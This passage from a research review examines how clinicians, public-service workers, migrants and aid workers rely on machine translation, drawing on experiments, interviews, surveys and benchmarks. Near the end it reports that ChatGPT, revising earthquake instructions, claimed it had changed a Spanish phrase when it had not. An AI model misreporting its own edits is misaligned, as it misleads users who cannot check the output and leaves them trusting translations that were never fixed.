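| Handing over only the best label | 69% | 33% | 0.9 | 0.0 |

On these assumptions, the two groups were about equally poor at telling bad translations from good, and nearly all of the difference between them was caution. (An average confidence of 3 or 5 instead of 4 would change the estimates for good translations by less than ten percentage points.)

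The second assumption is harder to defend, because backtranslation may reveal gross errors much better than slight ones. If the backtranslation group caught only half of the seven inadequate translations outside the six, they would have withheld about 55% of the good ones, not 72%. Their $d'$ for the dangerous errors alone would then be about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the label group on the same assumption. In that case, backtranslation would have helped physicians recognise danger as well as making them warier. The published figures fit both accounts. In either case, the physicians with backtranslation probably withheld more than half of the good translations, because otherwise they would have to have caught fewer than 40% of those other seven.

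Backtranslation might have this effect because clumsy English gives a physician a reason to refuse a translation, whatever the quality of the Chinese. For a sentence about a patient who had fainted after getting an IV placed, the backtranslation read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The quality model rated the Chinese translation as consistent with the original. Chinese verbs have no tense, so even a faithful translation can come back in the wrong tense.

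Marine Carpuat, one of the researchers, says in the University of Maryland's *Evaluating Machine Translation Systems in Emergency Rooms* that strategies people devise for themselves, such as backtranslation, "can be misleading". If backtranslation misled these physicians, it probably did so mainly by making good translations look bad. The lay people in the later Spanish experiment rejected good translations less often, withholding only a fifth of them after seeing a backtranslation.

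The paper gives accuracy on individual sentences only with the aids, so it's unclear how much backtranslation changed the physicians' decisions. The physicians may have trusted the translations at first and become wary when they saw the backtranslations. Or they may have been wary from the start, and the labels, 24 of which were the best or the middle one, may have reassured the other group. Anyone with the individual answers could settle this by counting how many good and bad translations each group withheld before and after seeing its aid.

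Misinformation researchers have run into the same difficulty. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise false stories. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested Indian participants on true and fake headlines before and after playing, and found no improvement in telling them apart. It also discusses an earlier analysis, which found that players mostly became more likely to call any headline fake. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that a change in bias alone can look like a benefit, depending on the mix of true and fake headlines in the test. Similarly, a translation aid that only makes people more suspicious of every translation can look useful if researchers judge it by a table of bad translations.

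### Which aid does less harm

More caution is worth having when errors are common or costly enough. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the standard calculation, which weights the value of each possible outcome by how often it occurs. Let $p$ be the share of translations that are harmful, and let a harmful error be $K$ times as bad as a wait for an interpreter. The expected loss per translation, counting each wait as 1, is

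$$L = p\,[(1-H)K + H] + (1-p)F$$

The next table shows which policy has the lowest expected loss under the first set of estimates for $H$ and $F$. The 8% column uses the rate of harmful errors that Khoong and colleagues found in translations into Chinese in 2019.

| Policy with the lowest loss | 1% of translations harmful | 8% of translations harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | $K$ below 52 | $K$ below 7 |
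| Use quality labels | 52 to 118 | 7 to 15 |
| Use backtranslation | 118 to 214 | 15 to 26 |
| Withhold everything | above 214 | above 26 |

Labels suit moderate stakes and backtranslation suits higher ones, but each is the best choice only over a limited range. With a $K$ of 50, as in the report's earlier example, neither aid would be worth using at either error rate. The doctor would do slightly better to hand over every translation at the 1% rate, and to wait for an interpreter every time at the 8% rate. Backtranslation does better under the second set of estimates, where it would be the best policy for $K$ between about 9 and 41 at the 8% rate.

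These boundaries depend on an interpreter being available. In UCSF's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong says that fewer than three in ten outpatient settings can offer a professionally translated care plan. If the patient would otherwise get a sheet in English, $K$ is smaller, which favours the labels or no check at all.

The experiment's scoring does not account for $K$. At least four of the 13 inadequate translations apparently carried little risk, but a physician who sensibly passed one of them lost as many points as an equally confident physician who passed a translation with a wrong dose.

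### How the experiment differed from a hospital

About a third of the sentences carried at least a moderate risk, four times the rate that Khoong and colleagues found in Chinese. At the lower rate, cautious physicians would withhold many more harmless sentences for each harmful one they caught. If the first estimates held for 1,000 sentences with 80 harmful ones, physicians with backtranslation would withhold about 730, more than 90% of them harmless. They would hand over about 270, of which 4% would still be harmful. Physicians with labels would hand over about 745, of which 6% would be harmful.

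Physicians also give patients whole instruction sheets rather than single sentences. A physician who rejected 72% of good sentences, each independently of the others, would almost never approve five good sentences in a row. In practice, physicians would probably accept a few odd phrases or stop checking.

Everyone first judged the translations without help, so some of the improvement with labels could have come from seeing the same sentences twice. The backtranslation group also saw them twice and barely improved, which suggests that rereading alone did little, unless backtranslation cancelled out the benefit. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because both followed the same order and the researchers assigned the aids at random.

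The researchers told the physicians to ignore lawsuits and regulations and consider only whether the patient would understand. This was a sensible way to isolate their judgement of the translation, but a doctor who worries about being sued has another reason to withhold it. Physicians may therefore hand over translations less often in a hospital than they did in the experiment.

The physicians also had to assume that they had already gone through the instructions with the patient and an interpreter. This makes a bad translation less dangerous, because a patient who has heard the right dose may notice a wrong one on the sheet. It also makes withholding the translation less harmful, because the patient has heard the instructions at least once. The first effect favors handing over the translation and the second favors withholding it, and which is stronger depends on how much the patient remembers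 at home. When a ward uses machine translation because it has no interpreter, the patient has only the sheet to rely on.

### What carries over to newer systems

Both the translations and the quality model are now several generations old. Kong and colleagues found ChatGPT-4 generally more accurate than Google Translate, especially in Chinese and Russian. If harmful errors have become rarer, a check that makes doctors refuse most good translations is harder to justify.

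Newer systems could also change how useful backtranslation is. A language model usually writes smooth English, so physicians would see fewer phrases like "after the vein injection" and might refuse fewer good translations. But it can also restore a meaning in the English that the Chinese had lost, as Oksanen's trained model did with "must". The 94% who withheld the antibiotic instruction were reacting to one version of Google Translate, and their success may not carry over to a model whose errors are harder to see in the backtranslation.

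Quality estimation has moved closer to what the physicians asked for. *MedVAL* (2025) describes a language-model checker that grades the risk of a medical text and lists its reasons. In one example, a summary of a chest scan mentioned signs of pneumonia that the findings had ruled out, and both the checker and a physician graded it as high risk. The checker's grades agreed closely with physicians' grades on summaries of radiology reports, but those summaries are in the reader's own language. For a related test set, *MedVAL-Bench*, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs across six tasks, including translation. Agreement with these grades would show that a checker can recognise a dangerous translation. Physicians could still misread its warnings, as many misread a label indicating that a translation kept most of the meaning.

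## Interviews and surveys of health and public service workers

The physicians in that experiment had to ignore the risk of lawsuits and assume that an interpreter had already reviewed the instructions. In practice, clinicians worry about who will be blamed, and they often use machine translation because there is no interpreter. Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 American clinicians about how they cope for *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*. Fifteen worked in family medicine or in obstetrics and gynaecology, and the researchers recruited through personal referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of how clinicians reason than of how common each habit is. Even the number of users is unclear. The paper reports that 19 of the 20 used Google Translate to check words in a language they partly knew, but also describes only "a handful" as having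 used it.

### When clinicians use an app and when they refuse

The clinicians preferred professional interpreters and mostly used an app when they couldn't get one. A family doctor described waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning to get an interpreter for a patient who spoke a rare language, then using Google Translate out of "sheer desperation". Another typed messages back and forth with a Russian-speaking patient on a Sunday. A kidney specialist thought one or two short questions didn't justify the time it takes to call an interpreter. These reasons all concern $C$, the cost of the alternative in the threshold rule, not how often the app is wrong.

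They refused to use an app to get a patient's consent, for example to surgery. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate," the kidney specialist said. They were more relaxed about using one to take a patient's history or ask about pain, because a misunderstanding carried less legal risk. But legal risk doesn't reliably indicate medical risk. If an app mistranslates the name of a drug that the patient is allergic to, the mistake could be more dangerous than a badly explained consent form.

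*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) used the same interviews to study trust. One surgeon used Google Translate to check a word while counselling a patient, but only in Spanish, because they couldn't tell whether translations into other languages were right. This policy is safe, but it helps only patients whose language the surgeon already knows fairly well.

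Clinicians are often told to use translation tools cautiously, but the advice rarely explains how. Several clinicians wanted a hospital board or medical society to vet the software. One obstetrician said of a certified medical translation tool, "I don't think I would question that." But a certified tool can still produce a bad translation, and a clinician who doesn't question it is less likely to notice. In *Usability of technological tools to overcome language barriers in healthcare*, Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 studies of translation apps and concluded that the field has no binding standards for judging their quality, so a certifier would have little to test a tool against.

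### Checking whether the patient understood

The clinicians had several ways of checking that a message had been understood. They described most of these as checks on human interpreters, and some work less well with an app.

| Check | With an interpreter | With an app |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the patient's face | A calm reaction to bad news suggests that the patient did not hear it | Works much the same way when the patient is in the room |
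| Time the translation | Two minutes of talk for one short sentence suggests that the interpreter added something | Little use, because an app doesn't hold side conversations |
| Ask for the message back in English | The interpreter repeats what they told the patient | The app makes a new translation, which may hide an error in the first |
| Ask the patient to explain the plan | The interpreter translates the patient's answer | The app translates the answer, and may get that wrong too |

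Watching a patient's face to check a translation works best when the message should provoke a reaction. It is less useful for catching a wrong dose, because the patient has no reason to look surprised.

Asking the patient to explain the plan, which clinicians call teach-back, is a much stronger test. One orthopaedic surgeon ended every conversation this way, and explained again or found someone to help if the patient had not understood something. If the answer comes back wrong through an app, the surgeon can't tell whether the patient misunderstood or the app mistranslated the reply, but either is a reason to try again. A detailed correct answer is reassuring, because an error in translating the plan would have to be cancelled by another in translating the reply. A wrong answer can be hard to sort out, because an app may not translate a word the same way in both directions, so neither person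 can easily refer back to what the other said.

One family doctor had no interpreter for patients who spoke Marshallese, a Pacific language. The doctor mimed or drew the instructions, then had the patient mime or draw them back. Translation errors can't affect this check, but it only works for instructions that people can mime or draw.

### Why a patient's "yes" is weak evidence

Asking whether the patient understands is quicker, but patients tend to say yes. A midwife described the response as "Yes, yes, yes, yes." Some patients told the doctor they understood the plan, then expressed doubts to a nurse. The clinicians thought patients might be deferring to authority, trying not to waste the doctor's time, or unable to put a question into English. Immigrants without legal status might have further reasons to avoid making trouble. English speakers also tended to say yes, but the clinicians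 found this more pronounced among patients who spoke other languages.

Other patients sincerely say they understand but are wrong. Mehandru and colleagues' later paper on the physician experiment cites evidence that patients can overestimate how well they understand a discharge plan, especially if the plan is complicated or they know little about health.

Asking patients whether they understood may do little to identify those who didn't. As a made-up example, suppose that 10% of patients have misunderstood, and that 80% of them say yes when asked, compared with 95% of the patients who understood. Then 8.6% of the patients who say yes have misunderstood, which is only slightly lower than the 10% among all patients.

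With machine translation, a patient can also truthfully say they understand the text when the translation is wrong. A patient whose sheet mistakenly said to keep taking the kidney medicine would have had no reason to question it. Only asking the patient to explain the plan could have exposed the error, because they would have said they were going to keep taking the drug.

Some clinicians thought patients should hold the device so that they could type their symptoms and questions. A doctor can also learn more from a patient's question than from a "yes", because the question shows what the patient thinks the doctor said.

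### How many health workers use these tools

Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger survey of health and psychosocial workers in the last three months of 2025, reported in *Healthcare providers’ use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings*. They analysed 443 responses, 258 from Germany and 185 from Romania. Overall, 65% of respondents had used a translation app at work in the previous three months.

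| | Germany | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used a translation app | 74.0% | 52.4% |
| Relied on the patient's adult family or friends | 56.6% | 38.4% |
| Relied on a child from the patient's family or friends | 38.0% | 3.2% |
| Used a qualified interpreter | 30.6% | 4.3% |
| Knew of workplace guidelines on translation tools | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Had received training in using them | 3.5% | 1.6% |

More of the German workers had relied on a child than on a qualified interpreter. Across both countries, only 16 people knew of any guidelines and only 12 had received training. About 44% used their own phone or another personal device. Google Translate was by far the most familiar tool, and only 4% mentioned ChatGPT or another language model.

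The Romanian workers probably used apps less because they had less need for them. The typical Romanian respondent estimated that language barriers affected 1% of their encounters, compared with 20% in Germany. The foreign language the Romanian workers encountered most often was English, which many of them may have known.

Use also depended on the job. Among paramedics and other technical staff, nearly all of them German, 55% had used an app for an entire conversation, compared with 11% of psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers. This fits the clinicians' view that apps suit short, practical exchanges, though a paramedic at the roadside is also less likely to find an interpreter.

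The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and 316 of the 777 people who started the questionnaire did not finish it. The 65% figure therefore describes only these respondents, not all health workers in either country. It also includes apps that offer only ready-made phrases, although few respondents named such an app.

### What predicts the intention to use an app

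Kreienbrinck and colleagues also tested which attitudes were associated with a stronger intention to use translation technology in future. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard framework in which people's intention to use a technology depends largely on how useful and how easy to use they find it. They ran this analysis on the German answers only.

Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.42 after adjustment for the other factors. Among workers who gave similar answers otherwise, those who rated the tools one standard deviation more useful tended to have an intention 0.42 standard deviations stronger. The coefficients were 0.22 for a favourable general attitude and 0.18 for ease of use. Concern about accuracy did not reliably predict intention (coefficient 0.03, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.22), and neither did privacy concerns or encouragement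 from the employer.

Yet 70% of the German workers named accuracy as an obstacle to using the tools, more than named any other obstacle. Someone who thinks an app is often wrong will probably also rate it as less useful, so comparing workers who gave the same usefulness rating removes much of accuracy's influence from the result. Kreienbrinck and colleagues suggest that worry about accuracy may also affect which tools people choose and when they use them, rather than whether they use any. A nurse could have serious doubts about an app and still plan to use it for directions to the X-ray department.

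The survey also can't show that finding the tools useful led workers to intend to use them, or the reverse. "This tool helps me in my work" and "I intend to use this tool" are nearly the same opinion, and the workers gave both answers in one sitting. Still, workers who worried about accuracy did not report a clearly weaker intention to use the tools.

### Public services in the United Kingdom

Vieira's survey of British workers, conducted between February and April 2024, covered more professions. He recruited through Prolific, a website whose members answer questionnaires for small payments. Of the 2,520 people who answered the screening questions, 81% worked in health or social care, 10% in legal services, 5% in emergency services and 4% in the police. Almost 40% reported using machine translation at work. The published figure of 33% counts only the 829 who also gave usable answers to the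 full questionnaire.

Of these 829, 18% had used machine translation at least once a week in the previous year, 22% about once a month, and 48% only a few times. The most common purpose, which 56% reported, was to talk to someone in the same place. Nearly all had used Google Translate, and 10% had asked ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for a translation.

Among respondents, 72% said their workplace training had never mentioned machine translation, and only 11% clearly remembered that it had. Yet 15% said their employer recommended using it, although National Health Service (NHS) guidance for primary care advises against it. Vieira suspects that some of them were describing what their colleagues usually did. One nurse said the recommended procedure was to call a professional, but that bookings rarely matched the times when staff needed one.

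Employers' statements are even less reliable than workers' memories. In reply to freedom of information requests, some NHS trusts have said their staff do not use machine translation, while at least one has admitted that staff occasionally use it against the trust's advice. The University of Surrey's *Enhancing Preparedness of Public Services to Manage AI risk in Multilingual Communication*, a project that began with a request to all NHS trusts, describes the use of such tools as common, often with no clear accountability when something goes wrong.

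### Satisfied users and errors nobody noticed

The British users were very satisfied with machine translation, with 81% saying it had worked well for their purposes and 82% saying they would choose it again. Only 11% thought it had involved more risks than benefits. Almost nine in ten felt at least somewhat confident that they could overcome a language barrier with it.

English was the first language of 93% of the workers, and they most often needed translations between English and Polish. Almost a third could read a menu in French, but few knew any Polish. Those who didn't could tell whether a conversation had continued, but not whether the Polish speaker had received the right message.

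An example with invented numbers shows how much unnoticed errors could distort such answers. A worker uses an app 12 times a year. One translation in ten contains a serious error, and the worker notices one in five of these errors. There is a 72% chance of at least one serious error during the year, but only a 22% chance that the worker notices any. A second worker uses a different app, also 12 times a year. It makes serious errors in only one translation in 50, but all of them are obvious, so this worker also has a 22% chance of noticing an error. The two would probably give similar answers in a satisfaction survey, though the first app makes serious errors five times as often.

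Satisfaction is better evidence that an app made communication easier than that it translated accurately. In an earlier review that Kreienbrinck and colleagues cite in their 2025 paper, 93% of health care providers reported that translation tools had improved communication. A nurse who has tried gestures and then an app can judge which made it easier to communicate.

About a third of the British workers who used the app had sometimes combined it with help from a person who spoke the language. That person might have caught a mistake, a check that the example leaves out. Satisfied workers may therefore be describing the app and the helper together.

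Workers' answers are more trustworthy on matters they can observe, such as whose phone they used or whether anyone trained them. Even then, people forget minor uses or leave out uses their employer forbids. In his book *Translate*, Vieira reports that some people who said they never used machine translation at work then described using it there.

### Patients left without a translation

These surveys can't show how often workers are too cautious. A worker who doesn't use a translation app may have an interpreter, speak the language or never face a language barrier. Nobody records when workers decide against using machine translation, so nobody can tell when it would have been good enough.

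The American interviews include one likely example. A Russian-speaking woman who had learned during pregnancy that she had HIV turned down an interpreter because she didn't want anyone else to know. During the birth, her doctor could not explain that she was receiving antiretroviral drugs, or that staff would take the baby away to give it the same kind of drugs and draw blood. With a translation on a phone screen, the doctor might have told her this without involving another person, as happened with the Russian-speaking patient on the Sunday. This would also have had risks, including sending her diagnosis to a software company, and the doctor doesn't mention whether they considered it.

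Rules can also stop people from using a tool that would help. A dementia support worker in Vieira's survey knew that staff were "not really meant to use Google Translate", but used it to reassure very distressed patients with simple sentences, because staff would otherwise have had to restrain and sedate them. A mistranslation of "you are in hospital, we are trying to help" would probably do less harm than restraint and sedation.

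Few of the workers who had never used machine translation at work rejected it outright. Many hadn't needed it, some distrusted its accuracy, and others were following their employer's policy. One health worker, who had to use the official translation service, answered "sadly, no". Many of the others seemed ready to use an app for almost anything, including medical histories, without mentioning any risk. Uncritical willingness therefore looks more common than excessive caution in this group, though these workers were predicting what they would do.

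Refusing an app does less harm when someone else can translate, but human services often fail too. At a university hospital in Frankfurt, Olsavszky, Bazari and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Translation Platform (Translatly) to Overcome Communication Barriers in Clinical Care*, tested a service that connects doctors with volunteer interpreters by phone or video. It had 170 volunteers, mostly medical students. In two months, doctors made 39 requests and 23 went unanswered. (Some of the researchers work for the company behind the service, which gives them little reason to exaggerate its failures.)

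Without machine translation, written instructions often aren't translated at all, as happened for 92% of the patients in a study that Wu and colleagues cite. Some of those patients may have read English well enough, or had a relative who did. But if a hospital bans machine translation because of its error rate and doesn't replace it, the rest get instructions they can't read.

Hospitals can partly avoid this choice by using fixed-phrase apps, whose sentences professionals translated in advance. A clinic at a German arrival centre for refugees tried one in 13 languages, and 76% of users found it easy to use. Staff can use such an app to ask a patient where it hurts with little risk of a mistranslation, but it can't translate an answer that its makers did not expect.

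## Field studies of migrants, aid workers and everyday users

The workers in those surveys could report only the errors they had noticed. Finding the rest requires comparing what one person meant with what the other understood. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, did this for 19 text conversations. People acted out everyday disputes through Google Translate, then went over the transcript with a researcher.

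### Conversations compared with the originals

In each pair, one person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a Nigerian language. They played a landlord and a tenant who needed repairs, a client and a cleaner discussing workplace safety, or a parent and a prospective nanny. They had about 20 minutes to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet, and 10 of the 19 pairs did so. Participants saw their own messages and translations of their partner's, but not the partner's original words. They marked confusing messages with an emoji that the partner couldn't see. Those writing in the other languages also knew English, so in the interviews they could read what their partner had written and say whether they had misunderstood it.

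Of the 628 messages, 236 (38%) caused some misunderstanding or had a translation that was marked as confusing or later corrected. Participants became suspicious when the wording was odd or when a message didn't fit the conversation. One landlord easily blamed the software for stray Igbo words and for "self-interest to talk", which should have read "I have something to tell you". But when the tenant later asked when someone could fix the ceiling, the English version read "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling", and the landlord thought the tenant was being rude.

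When people were confused, they mostly carried on without asking. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages where the reader ignored the confusing part, 21 where the reader guessed and 20 where the reader asked for clarification. Ignoring a phrase is often sensible, because the rest of the message may be enough. But the sender gets a relevant-looking reply and assumes the whole message was understood. One Tagalog speaker, confused by a message that seemed to say roofs were out of use on Sundays, ignored that part and asked when they could start.

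Asking for clarification or rephrasing could also cause problems. In one Igbo conversation, the software mistranslated a simple clarifying question so badly that the Igbo speaker thought their partner was tired of the conversation. An English speaker playing a client kept simplifying a polite question until the cleaner understood it, but by then it had become an order.

The most worrying error went unnoticed during the conversation. A parent wrote that one child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen (an adrenaline injector). The Igbo translation led the nanny to think the child was stubborn. He replied, "I can handle them", and the parent moved on. At the start of his interview afterwards, he said he had understood everything.

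Robertson and Díaz describe such unnoticed misunderstandings as rare, but they could count only those that came up in the interviews. With the English speakers, the interviewers concentrated on messages already marked as confusing, so they were less likely to find errors the speakers had missed. The bilingual participants could sometimes work out the English idiom behind a strange literal translation, which a tenant who knew no English could not do. But a real parent would probably have asked more about a dangerous allergy.

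### What a reply can reveal

A doctor who hands out a mistranslated leaflet gets no reply that would expose the mistake. In a conversation, each reply gives some evidence of what the other person understood. Researchers call building up this evidence "grounding", and people demand more evidence when a misunderstanding would matter more.

Like a patient's "yes", the reply "I can handle them" was weak evidence of understanding, because a nanny who had misunderstood could easily have said it too. A detailed reply is stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in ten is misunderstood, and that 30% of nannies who understood the message about the allergy would reply by explaining how to use the EpiPen, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Such a reply would lower the chance of a misunderstanding from 10% to about 0.4%. The parent would have learned more by asking what the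 nanny would do if the child ate a cashew. Sending one question at a time would also have helped, because a reply to three questions can easily skip the one that was misunderstood.

This check works less well when one person gets much better translations than the other, because the person who receives clear messages may not see why the other keeps asking questions. The English readers marked messages as confusing more often than their Spanish, Farsi and Igbo partners did, but less often than their Tagalog partners. One Igbo speaker remembered a conversation as smooth, but his partner said it would have left her "super frustrated" in real life.

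### Migrants with a phone and no interpreter

Robertson and Díaz based their scenes on the experiences of migrants whom Liebling and colleagues (2020) interviewed for *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI*. Sixteen of these migrants lived in Chennai, in southern India, and spoke Hindi but not the local language, Tamil. All had relied on help from a bilingual friend, colleague or stranger. Of the eight whom the researchers visited at home, only three had smartphones, and reading was a barrier for many. One man typed English into Google Translate, listened to the Tamil and tried to repeat it. If that failed, he showed the listener the screen.

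The other nine were immigrants with little English in a large American city. Eight used Google Translate as their main way of communicating with people who didn't speak their language, and the ninth couldn't read. One called it "my right hand". The app worked well enough for finding trousers in a shop or getting the gist of a utility bill. Most of the nine complained that translations were often wrong or made no sense, and a woman who cleaned houses sometimes saw obscenities appear on her screen. They used the app anyway, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trusting a system and relying on it.

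People who could read had one partial check when they spoke into the app, because they could see whether it had transcribed their words correctly before translating them. This catches misheard words, but the app can still translate a correct transcript badly.

Migrants bore most of the burden of these arrangements. The cleaner, who also cared for an elderly man, had lost good clients because they had no patience with the app. On one job she found hazardous conditions and demands that weren't in her work order. She could use the app to follow instructions but not to argue, and she feared a complaint, so she did most of what the client wanted. Two immigrants took public transport to a community centre and queued for an interpreter just to make phone calls. Another two avoided doctors altogether.

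Human helpers had drawbacks too. One migrant in Chennai depended on their boss to interpret. Parents there suspected that their children left things out when interpreting at meetings with teachers, and some stopped going. In the American city, a man whose brother spoke to the landlord for him saw the landlord become angry but did not know what his brother had said. In the worst case, nobody translated. After a man allegedly pepper-sprayed a woman at work, the police took their account from him, the only English speaker in the room. She learned from her lawyer that the police report blamed her.

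Parents of sick children face a similar problem at home. Tse, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers of children with chronic conditions at Stanford's children's health network in 2023. The network's patient website had menus in Spanish but did not automatically translate doctors' notes, test reports or medication instructions. Fourteen caregivers put such text through online translation, and ten often asked their children or other relatives for help. One caregiver photographed the screen of her phone with a second phone so an app could translate the picture. Another said her son struggled with the "weird names" of medicines.

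One caregiver read a translation suggesting that something was seriously wrong with her son's liver. This frightened her, so she looked for more information and discovered that the software had made a mistake. If it had made a serious liver problem sound harmless, she would have had much less reason to check. Interviews are therefore unlikely to reveal reassuring mistakes, though they can reveal frightening ones like this.

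Under American rules, a hospital may not rely on a child or other companion to translate for a patient, and a qualified translator must oversee machine translation. Because the hospital has left the notes in English, caregivers at home end up relying on children or other companions and using machine translation without a qualified translator. All 20 caregivers wanted translation built into the website, ideally at the press of a button. This would save them a lot of copying and photographing, but it would not make the translations easier to check.

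Neither group of researchers checked the translations against the originals, so we don't know how often these migrants and caregivers acted on a bad one. For *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, Cronin, Kelly and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of live conversations between clinicians and migrant patients. Only five of the 220 articles they screened qualified, including the interviews by Liebling and colleagues and the earlier interviews with 20 American clinicians. They found no evidence that anyone had tested Google Translate for patient safety in such conversations. Yet 61% of Irish family doctors in a survey they cite used it with patients who had limited English.

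### Aid work in languages the software handles badly

Parra Escartín and Moniz, in *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Machine Translation and Crowdsourcing*, expect many of those involved in a sudden disaster to turn to machine translation and volunteers, because nobody can predict which languages people will need. O'Brien and Federici (2020), in *Crisis translation*, argue from disaster research that translation is a perennial problem and deserves more attention from disaster managers. They do not test whether people rely on machine translation wisely.

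Translators without Borders, the best-known charity in this field, is now part of a larger organisation, CLEAR Global, which says it has more than 100,000 volunteer linguists. CLEAR Global reports that 28% of Rohingya refugees surveyed in 2018 said they lacked the information to make informed decisions, but the figure doesn't show how many lacked it because of language. CLEAR Global's *Disruptive humanitarians* lists machine translation tools, as well as chatbots that gave people in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo information about COVID-19 and Ebola.

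CLEAR Global's *From words to impact* (2025), an evaluation of its work in northeast Nigeria, concludes that translation and visual materials greatly improved access to aid information. Aid organisations had mostly worked in Hausa, and the programme persuaded them to add Kanuri, Fulfulde and several smaller languages. The evaluators could not estimate how many people this had reached. When the grant-funded translation service ended, many organisations struggled to find a suitable replacement.

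Commercial software would be a poor substitute in some of those languages. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. Translators without Borders had helped choose the languages in 2020, when more than half had no commercial system. Nearly all now have at least one, but Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde and Dinka, a language of South Sudan, still caused problems throughout. Microsoft and Claude supported none of the three, and Gemini could translate them only into English. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani, a different variety of Kurdish.

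Bansal and colleagues call a system usable for a language if its output meets minimum scores on two measures of overlap with a human translation. Such scores can show that a system is hopeless, but a translation with one wrong dose could still pass. The researchers used small versions of Gemini and Claude, so those companies' best models may do better.

Scores were much higher for translation into English than out of it, especially for languages with little training data. An aid worker may therefore read a clear English version of a question and wrongly assume that the answer will be translated equally well. In the role-plays, however, the English readers were usually more confused, possibly because their partners knew English and could guess what a bad translation meant. Some of the Igbo writers also couldn't type the accent marks their language uses, and the software often failed to translate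 messages without them.

Experience with an app can also go out of date, and users who can't read the output would have no way to notice. Microsoft's translations from English got worse in almost every language between 2023 and 2025, then mostly improved by 2026, although quality dropped sharply for Tagalog and Somali.

A system built for one purpose can do better. In *More than Tweets*, Cadwell, O'Brien and DeLuca trained a French-to-Swahili system on crisis-related text and tested it in a small study in Kenya. The output was useful, and people with no experience of correcting machine translation rated it well. But these participants spoke both languages and could correct the translations, so the study shows one way to use bilingual volunteers in an emergency but doesn't show how people manage without them.

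### Whether a warning label changes trust

Public bodies sometimes publish machine translation without telling readers that it may be wrong. Pięta and Valdez (2024), in *Migration and translation technologies*, describe Portugal's official health websites during COVID-19. The government paid for translations of basic advice, such as how to wash one's hands. Most other vital information, including vaccination recommendations, was available only in Portuguese or through a Google Translate button with no warning. The button didn't translate text inside images.

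Pięta and Valdez still consider this better than no translation, because the advice kept changing and there was no time to recruit translators for every language. They worry that poor translations could have made migrants trust and follow the government's advice less. This is plausible, but nobody measured what migrants read on these sites or did afterwards.

Telling readers that a person had corrected a machine translation might not have changed their response much. In *Comprehension and Trust in Crises*, Rossetti, O'Brien and Cadwell (2020) showed 61 Italian speakers flood advice translated by Google and told them that a person had corrected some of the messages but not others. In fact, a researcher had corrected all of them. Average trust was 3.35 out of 4 for messages labelled as corrected and 3.29 for those labelled as uncorrected. Participants also said they were about equally likely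 to follow both (3.38 and 3.35). Neither difference was statistically significant.

The participants had little reason to act on the label, since the Italian they read was good. The researchers thought it too risky to circulate flood advice with real errors, so the experiment can't show whether a label would make people more careful with a bad translation. Most participants also spoke excellent English, and people who say they would follow advice may not do so in a flood.

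### Earthquake instructions in Chinese and Spanish

People can also come to harm when an agency stops translating. The United States National Weather Service had used AI to help translate its warnings, which cut the time needed to translate hurricane information into Spanish from an hour to under ten minutes. In April 2025 it stopped translating its warnings, citing a lapsed contract. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym describe this decision in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) but do not report whether anybody missed a warning because of it. Their own experiment used earthquake instructions that an Australian state government's website offered only in English.

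ChatGPT-4o translated the text into Chinese and Spanish in October 2024. The researchers then cut it to about half its length, keeping the passages that looked wrong or ambiguous. Native speakers read the result without the English and answered questions about what they should do. The Chinese readers were 62 master's students of translation in Melbourne, and the Spanish readers were 55 undergraduates in Tarragona. The table shows how many readers chose the correct meaning for the questions their group answered.

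| Instruction in English | Chinese readers | Spanish readers | What others thought it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway (unless it is strong and close by) | 66% | 44% | Don't stand at the entrance; don't open a door or go through one |
| Take cover | 94% | – | – |
| Hold on | – | 79% | Hold on to yourself, or cover your head |
| Proceed cautiously (in a car, after the shaking) | – | 25% | Keep being cautious, without driving on |
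| Keep a simple list of what to do | 46% | – | Carry a to-do list, or a list of pending matters |

The instruction to drop to the ground caused the most dangerous confusion. The Chinese phrase can mean lying face down, which is risky in an earthquake. When Chinese readers chose among pictures of body positions, about half of their choices were wrong. Misreading "proceed cautiously" was less dangerous, because it would only lead someone to stay in a parked car. The error rates exaggerate the problems in the full text, because the researchers deliberately packed the doubtful passages together.

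Ayvazyan and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and use them to revise its translations. The revised Spanish said "door frame" instead of "door", and the Chinese to-do list became a list of safety steps. But the Chinese for "drop" stayed the same. ChatGPT also wrote that it had changed the Spanish for "proceed cautiously" when it hadn't, and a sender who reads no Spanish would probably have believed it. The researchers judged the new versions much better but did not repeat the comprehension test, so the gain in readers' understanding is their estimate.

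The students had also revised the first translations themselves, this time with the English in front of them, and they compared their versions with ChatGPT's. Only 13% of the Spanish students had corrected "door". Of those who hadn't, 30% called ChatGPT's correction unjustified, although it was right. By contrast, 44% of the Chinese students thought ChatGPT's new doorway instruction was better than their own, and another 27% thought it just as good, although it was still ambiguous. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that the instruction's natural style hid its vagueness.

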